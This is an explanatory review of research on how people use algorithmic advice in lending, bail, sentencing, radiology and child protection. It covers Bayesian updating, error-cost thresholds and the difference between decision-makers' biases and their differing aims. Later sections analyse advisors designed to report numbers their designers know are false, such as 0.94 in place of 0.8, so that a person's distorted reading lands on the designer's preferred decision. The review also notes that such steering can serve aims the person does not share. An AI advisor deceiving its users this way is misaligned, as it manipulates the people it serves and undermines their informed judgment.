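# Using algorithmic advice to counter human decision biases when advisor and decision-maker objectives differ

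## The advisor, the decision-maker and how their aims can differ

A bank's loan officer often decides on an application with the help of an algorithm that estimates the chance of repayment from the applicant's records. Suppose the algorithm correctly puts that chance at 0.8, but the officer treats it as 0.67. If the bank makes money only on loans with a better than 0.75 chance of repayment, the officer turns down a loan the bank should make. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, use such an officer to introduce a different kind of advice. An algorithm that had learned from past files how the officer shrinks high probabilities could report 0.94 instead. The officer would shrink 0.94 to 0.8 and approve the loan.

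Courts, hospitals and child protection agencies use algorithms to advise decision-makers. Developers usually train these algorithms to predict as accurately as possible and leave decision-makers to judge how to use the predictions. This approach has often had little effect on decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the evidence from criminal justice and concluded that algorithmic aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. These limited effects have led to interest in advice that accounts for the decision-maker's habits. But an advisor who can offset a decision-maker's mistakes in this way can also steer that person toward goals they do not share.

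### The chain from data to decision

Xu and Dean depict the process as a chain in which an algorithm uses data to produce a recommendation, and a person reads it and then makes a decision. The algorithm affects the outcome only through what the person does with the recommendation.

The advisor is the algorithm that makes a recommendation. The decision-maker is the person who receives the recommendation and normally makes the final decision. The designer is whoever builds or deploys the algorithm and sets its objective. An override occurs when the decision-maker's final choice differs from the recommendation.

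An algorithm's designer chooses the outcome that the score predicts and the policy behind the recommendation. This role is easy to overlook because the decision-maker sees only the score. In the early 2000s, Virginia built risk scores into its sentencing guidelines, partly to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. The scores served the state's policy, but judges kept the final say over each sentence and had their own views about the purpose of sentencing.

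### Beliefs before and after advice

To call a response to advice mistaken, we need a standard for a correct one. The usual standard compares a person's prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing new evidence, with their posterior, the probability they give it afterwards.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) ran an experiment with 377 US residents. In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An on-screen assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer.

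Bayes' rule determines how much the advice should change the decision-maker's belief. Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 0.1, and an algorithm then flags the image. Suppose also that, among patients with similar X-rays, the algorithm flags 80% of those who have pneumonia and 10% of those who do not. Out of 100 such patients, 10 have pneumonia, and the algorithm flags 8 of them. It also flags 9 of the 90 who do not have pneumonia. Of the 17 flagged patients, 8 have pneumonia, so the posterior is 8/17, or about 0.47.

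The same sum is shorter in odds, meaning the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of a flag if ill ÷ chance of a flag if well)

The prior odds of illness are 1 to 9. A flag is eight times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one, so it raises the odds to 8 to 9, again a probability of 0.47.

The radiologist has to know the two flagging rates to apply the rule. Much real advice comes without them, as a bare label or alert, and Kovach and colleagues point out that there is then no single correct posterior. They gave about half of their participants the assistant's accuracy and error rates. In both groups, people who were nearly certain changed their beliefs most when the assistant contradicted them, although under Bayes' rule with fixed error rates they should have changed them very little. The participants were members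 of the public guessing ages online, so the result is limited evidence of how far a judge or a doctor would move, but it suggests that publishing an advisor's error rates will not by itself make people use them properly.

### How costs fix a threshold

A posterior of 0.47 does not settle what the radiologist should do. Ordering follow-up for a healthy patient is a false positive, and sending an ill patient home is a false negative. If p is the probability of illness, follow-up carries an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, and no follow-up carries an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. The two are equal at

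p = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

This value of p is the threshold, the probability above which the person prefers to act. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used the choices of professional radiologists to estimate how bad they consider each type of error. At the median, a false positive was half as bad as a false negative, which puts the threshold at one third. By the same reasoning, the bank's threshold is 0.75 if a default loses three times what a repaid loan earns.

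Two radiologists see the same X-ray and the same flag, and both correctly calculate a posterior of 0.47. They still choose differently because they weigh the two possible errors differently. One has a threshold of one third and orders follow-up, while the other considers the errors equally bad, which makes the threshold one half, and does not order it.

Judges often disagree in this way. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it, jailing more defendants tends to reduce crime. Strict judges give priority to not releasing someone who will offend, while lenient judges give priority to not jailing someone who won't. More data would improve both judges' estimates of risk but wouldn't determine what level of risk justifies jail, so the review treats the choice of a threshold as a normative matter.

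Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, calls the range between two parties' thresholds the disagreement interval. For the two radiologists, it runs from one third to one half, and they disagree only about patients inside that range. So a designer and a decision-maker with quite different values may still want the same decision in most cases, if few cases fall between their thresholds.

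### Four reasons to depart from good advice

The loan officer's reason is an error in judging probabilities, not distrust of the program. The officer gives the figure of 0.8 less weight than it should have. This fits a long-standing finding in psychology that people overweigh small probabilities and underweigh large ones, which Xu and Dean model with a standard formula.

A person may also give the advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an algorithm trained on more than 220,000 images. The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the consensus of five chest specialists. Access to its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They moved toward the algorithm's predictions, but by the wrong amounts. In the model that best fit their reports, they gave the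 algorithm's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, whereas a correct reasoner would give each a weight of 1.

These weights act as exponents on the odds, and they matter a good deal in the pneumonia example. The flag should multiply the odds of illness by 8. At a weight of 0.26 it multiplies them by about 1.7. A radiologist with both estimated weights would finish at roughly 0.2 instead of 0.47, below the threshold of one third, and would order no follow-up. (The participants had a further fault: they treated the algorithm's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.)

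Decision-makers have good reason to depart from the advice when they have private information that the algorithm lacks. The algorithm in the radiology experiment used only the image. An opacity on an X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough in the patient's history points to pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. Radiologists who received the clinical history came 4% closer to the specialists' consensus than those who did not, so the history added useful information. Judges also have private information, such as a defendant's expressions of remorse, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that courtrooms are also full of striking cues, like demeanour, that may predict very little.

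The last reason is that the decision-maker has a different aim from the advisor. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how Virginia's judges used the state's risk scores. Young defendants scored high because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but judges were systematically lenient with them, in keeping with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by only 4 points. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures from the recommendations as suggestive of "alternative objectives".

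Aims can also differ for less principled reasons, such as pay. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) examined an experiment in which a bank paid loan officers by the volume of loans they made. The officers made 31% more new loans, and the default rate rose by 24%. An officer paid this way has a reason to approve an applicant whom the bank would rather refuse on the same facts.

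### What counts as a bias

Of these four reasons, only misjudging probabilities and underweighting advice are biases, if a bias is a systematic error by the decision-maker's own standards. The loan officer wants to lend to people who will probably repay, and would want to reconsider a decision after learning that they had treated a probability of 0.8 as 0.67. The radiologist would also want to reconsider after learning that they had given almost no weight to strong evidence.

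The radiologist who knows about the cough would rightly change nothing, and the designer would agree with the override if told about the cough. The Virginia judge would also change nothing, but the designer would still disagree after learning all the facts, because the two differ on how much a defendant's youth should matter. The designer and decision-maker have different objectives when they would want different decisions even if both knew the facts.

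The distinction matters for anyone who plans to adjust the advice. Reporting 0.94 in place of 0.8 helps an officer who misperceives probabilities. But if the officer marked the applicant down after hearing that the applicant's largest customer had closed, the inflated figure would cancel out real knowledge and produce a bad loan. If the officer is instead more cautious about defaults than the bank is, the bank would be using a false number to get its way. The officer's recorded decisions could look the same in all three situations, and Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason.

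Game theory papers often use "bias" to mean the difference in objectives itself, which can cause confusion because the word also means an error in judgment. Xu and Dean use it in both senses. Their loan officer misperceives a probability, but later in the same paper a "bias" parameter measures how far the judge's interests are from the algorithm's, and this judge "consciously desires a different outcome". Xu also describes a social worker as biased when he investigates too few reports of child maltreatment because investigating is burdensome to him, though he may be making no error given his own objectives.

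Some cases are hard to classify as either a bias or a different aim. A loan manager who favours applicants of his own racial group, another of Xu and Dean's examples, has a bias if he would be dismayed to learn of it and a different aim if he would defend it. A different aim can also lead to a bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that judges' ideology, which may begin as a preference for one kind of error, can later distort how they weigh the evidence.

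In practice, a decision-maker may have both information the algorithm lacks and aims that differ from the advisor's. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied loan officers at a Chinese company who decide on small business loans after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they drew on soft information, which does not appear in the recorded data, and less where their interests conflicted with the company's. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) models a hiring manager who may know things about a candidate that the algorithm does not and may also have preferences that the designer cannot see.

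### Three questions for a designer

How far a recommendation can move a decision depends on the decision-maker. The right number can lead Xu and Dean's loan officer to any probability, but a judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder will not choose a light one, whatever the algorithm recommends.

A difference in objectives can weaken the advisor's influence. An officer who discovers that 0.94 stands for 0.8 can convert the figure back. An officer who merely misperceives probabilities may have little reason to do so, but one who disagrees with the bank about which loans to make has a strong reason.

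The lender that Chen and colleagues studied has made its decisions in three ways. According to their slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, staff decided alone from 2016 to 2020, an algorithm decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then loan officers have decided after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. Xu describes how Allegheny County in Pennsylvania divides decisions by case. When the risk score on a report of child maltreatment passes certain thresholds, the system automatically accepts the report, and a social worker decides on the others. Handing the final decision to the other party in this way is called delegation. Whether a designer gains by delegating to a person depends on how much that person privately knows and on how wide the disagreement interval is.

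## What recommendations and overrides do in courts, hospitals and child protection

Courts, hospitals and child protection agencies usually let decision-makers override algorithmic advice. An override can add private information, such as the cough that was missing from the radiology algorithm's data. It can also bring back the bias the algorithm was meant to reduce, or serve an objective the designer does not share. Researchers have found all three effects in cases where the algorithm reported its estimate without adjusting for the decision-maker's habits.

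Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an influential simulation by Kleinberg and co-authors in which a bail algorithm that decided alone cut crime by up to 24.7%. Studies of judges who received algorithmic advice but kept the final decision have found much smaller effects, and those effects are hard to measure.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

To assess an override, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him. A defendant in jail cannot skip a court date, so the researcher cannot tell from the records whether the judge was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The problem also arises in hospitals, because a doctor who does not test a patient for a heart attack never learns what the test would have found.

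One simple way to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that this can mislead because a judge may have jailed someone over a fact that the score left out, such as a gang tattoo. In that case the jailed defendants are riskier than the released ones with the same score, and the assumption makes a well-informed detention look like a mistake.

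Researchers can use random assignment to get around the problem. Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so researchers can compare strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants. Researchers can also run experiments that randomize when a judge sees the advice.

### Bail judges against a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses random assignment in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there had received risk scores since the mid-2000s. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges under a version of the tool that ran from 2016 to early 2020. The tool adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of past convictions. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest separately, each from 1 to 6. A 6 for new arrests triggers a recommendation to detain, which happened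 in about 16% of cases.

Judges received the scores in a report that also contained details the algorithm ignored, including a full description of the charges. They usually decided from this report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, but 54% of those to detain and only 12% of those to release. Because the tool recommended release far more often, the two kinds of override were about equally common.

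A judge's results depend both on how well she predicts and on how strict she is. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, the comparison is with the 85% who have the lowest risk scores:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released − misconduct rate among the same share of defendants with the lowest scores

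Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. A judge who departs from the recommendations only because her threshold differs still ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm, so her effect is zero. The effect is positive if she ranks them less accurately than the algorithm and negative if she ranks them more accurately.

Court records show the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released, but not the rate if the algorithm had decided, because judges jailed some of the low-scoring defendants it would have released. To estimate the missing rate, Angelova and colleagues took all defendants below a given score and plotted, for each judge, the share released against the misconduct rate of those released. Some judges had released nearly everyone in the group, so almost none of their outcomes were missing. The researchers fitted a line through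 the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if judges had released the whole group. For all defendants together, this was 14.7%. They repeated this at other scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

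This result depends heavily on the random assignment of judges. Without it, a researcher who considered both the best and the worst case for how every jailed defendant would have behaved if released could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and placing bounds on the few remaining defendants, and found that at least 87% of judges still did worse.

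The same pattern could appear if judges had a different objective from the algorithm and cared about something other than misconduct. By law, bail judges in this city must consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might still worry more about violence than about missed court dates. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A difference in objectives therefore seems an unlikely explanation, though nobody can rule out every private motive. Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what judges want and found that at least 20% of judges in another bail dataset made systematic prediction mistakes.

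The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it at least as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. The two groups of judges also had similar politics and years of experience. Police work was the only background that predicted performance. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

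The better judges seem to have made better use of private information. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded data alone. The better judges outperformed this algorithm's imitation of them, so the other information they considered was helping them. The other judges did worse than their imitation. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to pretrial officers' warnings about aggravating factors, which predict a lot. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

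In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. These comparisons are only suggestive because they cover just 62 judges. Performance was fairly stable, though, as a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second.

### Overrides that serve another aim

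Sentencing judges may legitimately consider much more than risk, which makes their overrides harder to evaluate. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's risk scores influenced sentences. Nonviolent defendants who scored just low enough for the tool to recommend an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who scored just too high, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative.

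Stevenson and Doleac measured the policy's effect by comparing defendants it covered with defendants it did not, before and after it began. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones, which should have reduced reoffending, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to rely on the scores less over time.

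The judges' leniency toward young defendants explains part of this, because much of the score's predictive power comes from age. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac simulated strict adherence to the recommendations and found that it would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the overrides made sentencing worse depends on how one weighs those two results.

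The freedom to depart from the scores let judges be lenient with young defendants, but it also allowed departures that are harder to defend. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

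Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders, which could only authorise longer sentences, but sentences for this group fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score let judges share the blame if someone they released reoffended. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends damages a judge's career more than detaining someone who would not have reoffended.

### The effect of the recommendation itself

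Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky law to examine this idea more directly, studying about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that period, pretrial officers could tell judges whether a checklist rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to set no money bail for low and moderate risk defendants. It did not change the risk ratings or add a recommendation for high risk defendants.

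After this change, the share of low and moderate risk defendants who received no money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, compared with the high risk group. Part of the increase came from judges who had ignored the ratings until the law required them to consider the ratings. After allowing for these judges, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Judges could already learn the prediction before the change, which suggests that a recommendation influences them beyond the prediction it contains.

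Albright argues that the recommendations changed judges' decisions because a judge who follows one shares the blame for a mistake with whoever wrote it. The data are consistent with this explanation, but also with judges having come to share the legislature's view of when money bail is appropriate. Either way, the designer changed decisions without telling judges anything new about the defendants. Judges could still override a recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk", and they set money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

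Blame can also push judges to follow harsher recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct barely changed, so the judges were not using the advice better by following it more often. They returned to normal soon after the vote.

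### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Most evidence on risk scores comes from non-experimental comparisons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 such studies. It found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but its authors considered more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of methodological bias. The first randomized trial of a risk score with real judges ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

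In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), clerks calculated scores for every case with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool based on age and criminal history. The judge received a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go on a promise to return. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident.

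*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same team, shows how such a trial deals with missing outcomes. Suppose 70 of every 100 arrested people would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows this number, but random assignment makes it about the same with and without the printout. If judges correctly give signature bonds to 55 of these people with the printout and 52 without it, they wrongly impose cash bail on 15 with it and 18 without it. The printout therefore prevents three mistakes per 100 people, and the researchers would find the same difference if the true number were 65 or 75.

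Using interim data on 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's error rate when the judge saw the tool's recommendation. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still departed from it in roughly a quarter of those cases. Because the tool never made the decisions itself, the researchers could place only upper and lower limits on how it would have done alone, but they still concluded that it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did.

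The final results were similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary for the county, reports modest shifts toward the recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But the share of people who committed a new crime was about the same with the printout (28%) as without it (27%), and time in jail and racial disparities did not change.

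Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people very well in Dane County. Bail also made little difference to behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not under a stricter condition. If so, even a perfect advisor could have changed few outcomes, and the trial provides little evidence of how judges would use a good one.

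The Wisconsin tool did worse than the judge, while the mid-Atlantic algorithm did better than nearly all the judges there. The two studies differed in how they made the comparison, as well as in tool and place. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as written, including the designer's choice of threshold. A tool that ranks people well can still do badly on their test if its designer sets the threshold too low. Their result also depends on the weight given to unnecessary bail. With missed court dates as the outcome, the data clearly favoured the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful signature bond.

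### Doctors and child protection workers

Doctors make similar errors that advice could correct. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used an algorithm to estimate emergency patients' risk of a heart attack and compared the estimates with doctors' decisions to test. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and failed to test many whose risk was predictably high. Some of these untested high-risk patients later suffered serious harm or died, which gave the researchers some evidence about patients who had no test results. Fear or money could lead doctors to test too much, but would not also lead them to test too little, so the pattern suggests errors of judgment. However, these doctors never saw the algorithm's estimates. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did see an algorithm's predictions and became no more accurate on average.

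The evidence from child protection is more favourable to human decision-makers. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the screening tool to display wrong risk scores for some reports of maltreatment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that call screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could notice when a score did not fit it. In a randomized trial, Grimon and Mills showed child protection workers an algorithm's risk score for only some reports, and found fewer injuries among the children whose workers had access to the score.

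Differences in information may explain some of the contrast with bail. A screener who has talked to the caller knows things that no database contains, whereas the mid-Atlantic judges mostly worked from a short report and had little to add to the score.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

If people cannot tell good advice from bad, another option is to stop giving them advice before they decide. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

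The researchers simulated this procedure using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. Each dataset recorded what people decided with and without AI advice. Using independent judgments was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. For expert dermatologists, adding an explanation to the advice did not improve accuracy, while the independent procedure was 3 points more accurate than plain advice.

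The gain came from how each procedure handled disagreement. On average, the person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. People who received advice mostly kept their first answer. They adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, so they were right in about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of the cases where it was wrong, so they were right in about 21.

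On these averages, always siding with the AI would also have been right 21 times. So most of the tie-breakers' advantage over the people who received advice seems to come from giving the AI's answer more weight. The tie-breakers were worse at catching the AI's errors.

The procedure also takes more work, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. Berger and colleagues compared it with giving advice to one person, and its advantage might shrink if that person could also consult a colleague. The procedure works poorly when people are bad at the task. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, advice with explanations sometimes did better.

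Independent judgment also limits an advisor's power to persuade, which could matter when the designer has different aims. But the AI still has a vote, and the designer chooses its threshold. If the two sides disagree about how much risk justifies jail, the tie-breaker's vote depends on personal values as well as accuracy.

### Stronger advisors

The court tools in these studies were simple points systems, so people might make better use of a more capable advisor. Ethan Goh and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, in a randomized trial published in 2024. Fifty US doctors worked through written cases, and access to GPT-4 barely improved their diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

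A second trial, published in 2025, was more encouraging. In it, 92 doctors decided how to care for patients, a task where several answers may be reasonable. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone. So professionals sometimes do take up a language model's advice, and the kind of task seems to matter. Both trials used written cases and a model that is now far behind the best ones.

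A language model does not necessarily give better advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the same facts that the Wisconsin tool used and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the tool, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did.

In Berger and colleagues' figures, people accept correct contrary advice 34% of the time and reject wrong advice 80% of the time. Unless the advisor is right in fewer than about 55% of disagreements, a person with these rates would do no better than someone who always follows it. If the advisor is right in 90% of disagreements, that person would reach the right answer in only 39% of them. People may become more trusting as advisors improve, which would change these rates. If they don't, they will lose more accuracy by overriding advisors as the advisors improve.

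### What overrides add and what they cost

People are more willing to use an algorithm when they can override it. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to hand over the decision completely. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation first. Their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. Participants were also less likely to correct the worst recommendations than the better ones, so the right to intervene was a weak safeguard.

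Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the algorithm had made the decisions in their city without overrides, at the judges' existing release rates, there would have been about 300 fewer offences or missed court dates a year, saving at least $2.8 million. They also calculate that releasing everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, would have lowered the misconduct rate and produced a gain of about $58 million in earnings and government benefits. But the misconduct rate counts only people who are out of jail. It would fall from 15.9% to 14.7%, while the number of people who miss court or face a new arrest would rise from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

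A designer could try to keep the useful overrides and prevent the rest. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched the Wisconsin data for the best rule about when to show the judge a recommendation. The rule they found, which showed it only for people with high scores on every risk, lowered the error rate by just one percentage point. In the mid-Atlantic city, the larger gain would come from choosing which judges may override, since a tenth of them improve on the algorithm. But Angelova and colleagues could estimate that share much more reliably than they could identify the judges in it, because most judges had decided too few cases to tell whether their results reflected skill or luck.

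## Adjusting a recommendation to offset a known bias

A designer who knows how a person misreads a number can have the advisor report whichever number will lead that person to the decision they should make. The loan officer described by Xu and Dean is the simplest case. The same approach applies to people who give advice too little weight and to people who also consult another AI system. In most versions, the advisor must report a number that the designer knows is false.

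### Working back from the decision

Xu and Dean describe the officer with a decision function, a rule that turns the probability the algorithm reports into the probability the officer acts on. They take its form from the psychologists Gonzalez and Wu:

probability acted on = δ × n^γ ÷ (δ × n^γ + (1 − n)^γ)

Here n is the reported probability. The rule is easier to follow in odds:

odds acted on = δ × (reported odds)^γ

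Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, so psychologists call the function "linear in log odds".

The parameter γ controls the curvature, or how well the person tells one probability from another. If γ and δ both equal 1, the person perceives every probability as reported. As γ falls below 1, middling probabilities become harder to tell apart, so small ones look larger than they are and large ones look smaller. Xu and Dean compare the extreme case to a child who understands "certainly will" and "certainly will not" and treats everything else as "maybe". The parameter δ controls the elevation, raising or lowering the whole curve. A δ of 2 doubles the odds the person perceives, whatever probability the algorithm reports.

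The loan officer has a γ of 0.5 and a δ of 1. A true probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Raising 4 to the power 0.5 gives 2, and odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 0.67. For the officer to act on odds of 4 to 1, the algorithm has to report 16 to 1, which is 0.94. In general:

odds to report = (odds wanted ÷ δ)^(1/γ)

At the low end of the scale, the algorithm would lower its report. This officer sees an applicant's true chance of 0.2 as 0.33, so the algorithm would report 0.06.

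In Xu and Dean's second example, which concerns elevation, a judge deciding on pretrial release is more lenient toward women than toward men with the same score. Suppose a woman and a man should both receive a decision of 0.4, on a scale where higher is more favourable. The algorithm reports 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man, and the judge, whose decisions follow a different curve for each gender, arrives at 0.4 for both. The judge may be allowing for the fact that women are more likely than men to appear in court, rather than acting on prejudice. But if the algorithm's estimate already takes gender into account, the judge's adjustment counts it twice.

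### Which decisions are within reach

Xu and Dean say that an algorithm has full control over a case if some recommendation would lead the judge to exactly the decision the designer wants. Such a recommendation exists if and only if that decision is within the range of decisions the judge would ever make in a case of that kind.

The log-odds function meets this condition whenever γ is above zero. It rises continuously from 0 to 1, so exactly one report produces each possible decision.

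Other judges have a narrower range. One might never go above 0.6 for defendants charged with a violent offence, whatever the score. If the right decisions for these defendants all fall between 0.2 and 0.5, the algorithm can still produce every one of them, but no report will produce a decision of 0.8 when that is the right one. Yes-or-no decisions are less demanding, because the bank only needs its officer to act on a value above the threshold of 0.75, not on exactly 0.8.

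These results describe the best case for the designer. Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm estimates the right decision without error, that the designer knows the judge's curve, and that the judge has no private information and does not react to being steered. Estimating the curve from past decisions is itself a hard problem.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested this kind of correction on people. They trained one neural network to forecast rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay. They calibrated both, adjusting the forecasts so that, for example, it rains on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. They then passed each calibrated forecast through an approximate inverse of a standard probability-weighting curve, a one-parameter relative of Xu and Dean's. Their formula displays a forecast of 0.8 as about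 0.94.

In the rain task, 150 online participants rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 participants played loan officers and earned a bonus for approving good loans and refusing bad ones. Each participant saw 20 cases with forecasts from one of five versions of the system. Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's choices followed the forecasts. Adding the correction made their choices follow the forecasts significantly more closely in both tasks. Participants did not report trusting the corrected forecasts more.

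Nizri and colleagues measured agreement with the forecasts, which is weaker evidence than better decisions would be. They also applied the same curve to everyone, using a curvature that other researchers had estimated for Americans in an international survey, so the correction must have been too large for some participants and too small for others.

### Advice that gets too little weight

A person who reads the number correctly but gives it too little weight needs a different correction. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model the final decision as a weighted average:

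decision = (prior estimate + w × recommendation) ÷ (1 + w)

The weight w measures how much the recommendation counts relative to the person's own prior estimate. Suppose a manager is forecasting demand. The right figure is 100, the manager's prior estimate is 80, and the manager gives the recommendation and the prior estimate equal weight, so w is 1. An honest recommendation of 100 then produces a forecast of 90, while a recommendation of 120 produces the correct forecast of 100.

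The exaggeration grows quickly as the weight falls. If the manager gave the recommendation only a quarter of the weight of the prior estimate, the advisor would have to recommend 180. The manager might well ignore such an implausible forecast, and the model does not account for this reaction.

Liu and Sinchaisri's main interest is a complication that has become common. The manager may also put the question to a personal AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The designer can often predict the assistant's answer by asking it the same question, but does not know whether the manager will consult it. If the manager does, the decision becomes:

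decision = (prior estimate + w × recommendation + v × assistant's estimate) ÷ (1 + w + v)

where v is the weight on the assistant. The advisor has to make one recommendation that will serve in both situations. The recommendation with the smallest expected squared error is:

recommendation = target + (target − prior estimate) ÷ w + k × (target − assistant's estimate)

It starts from the target, adds enough to cancel the pull of the prior estimate, and then pushes against the assistant's error. The strength of that push depends on p, the probability that the manager consults the assistant:

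k = p × v × (1 + w)² ÷ (w × [(1 − p) × (1 + w + v)² + p × (1 + w)²])

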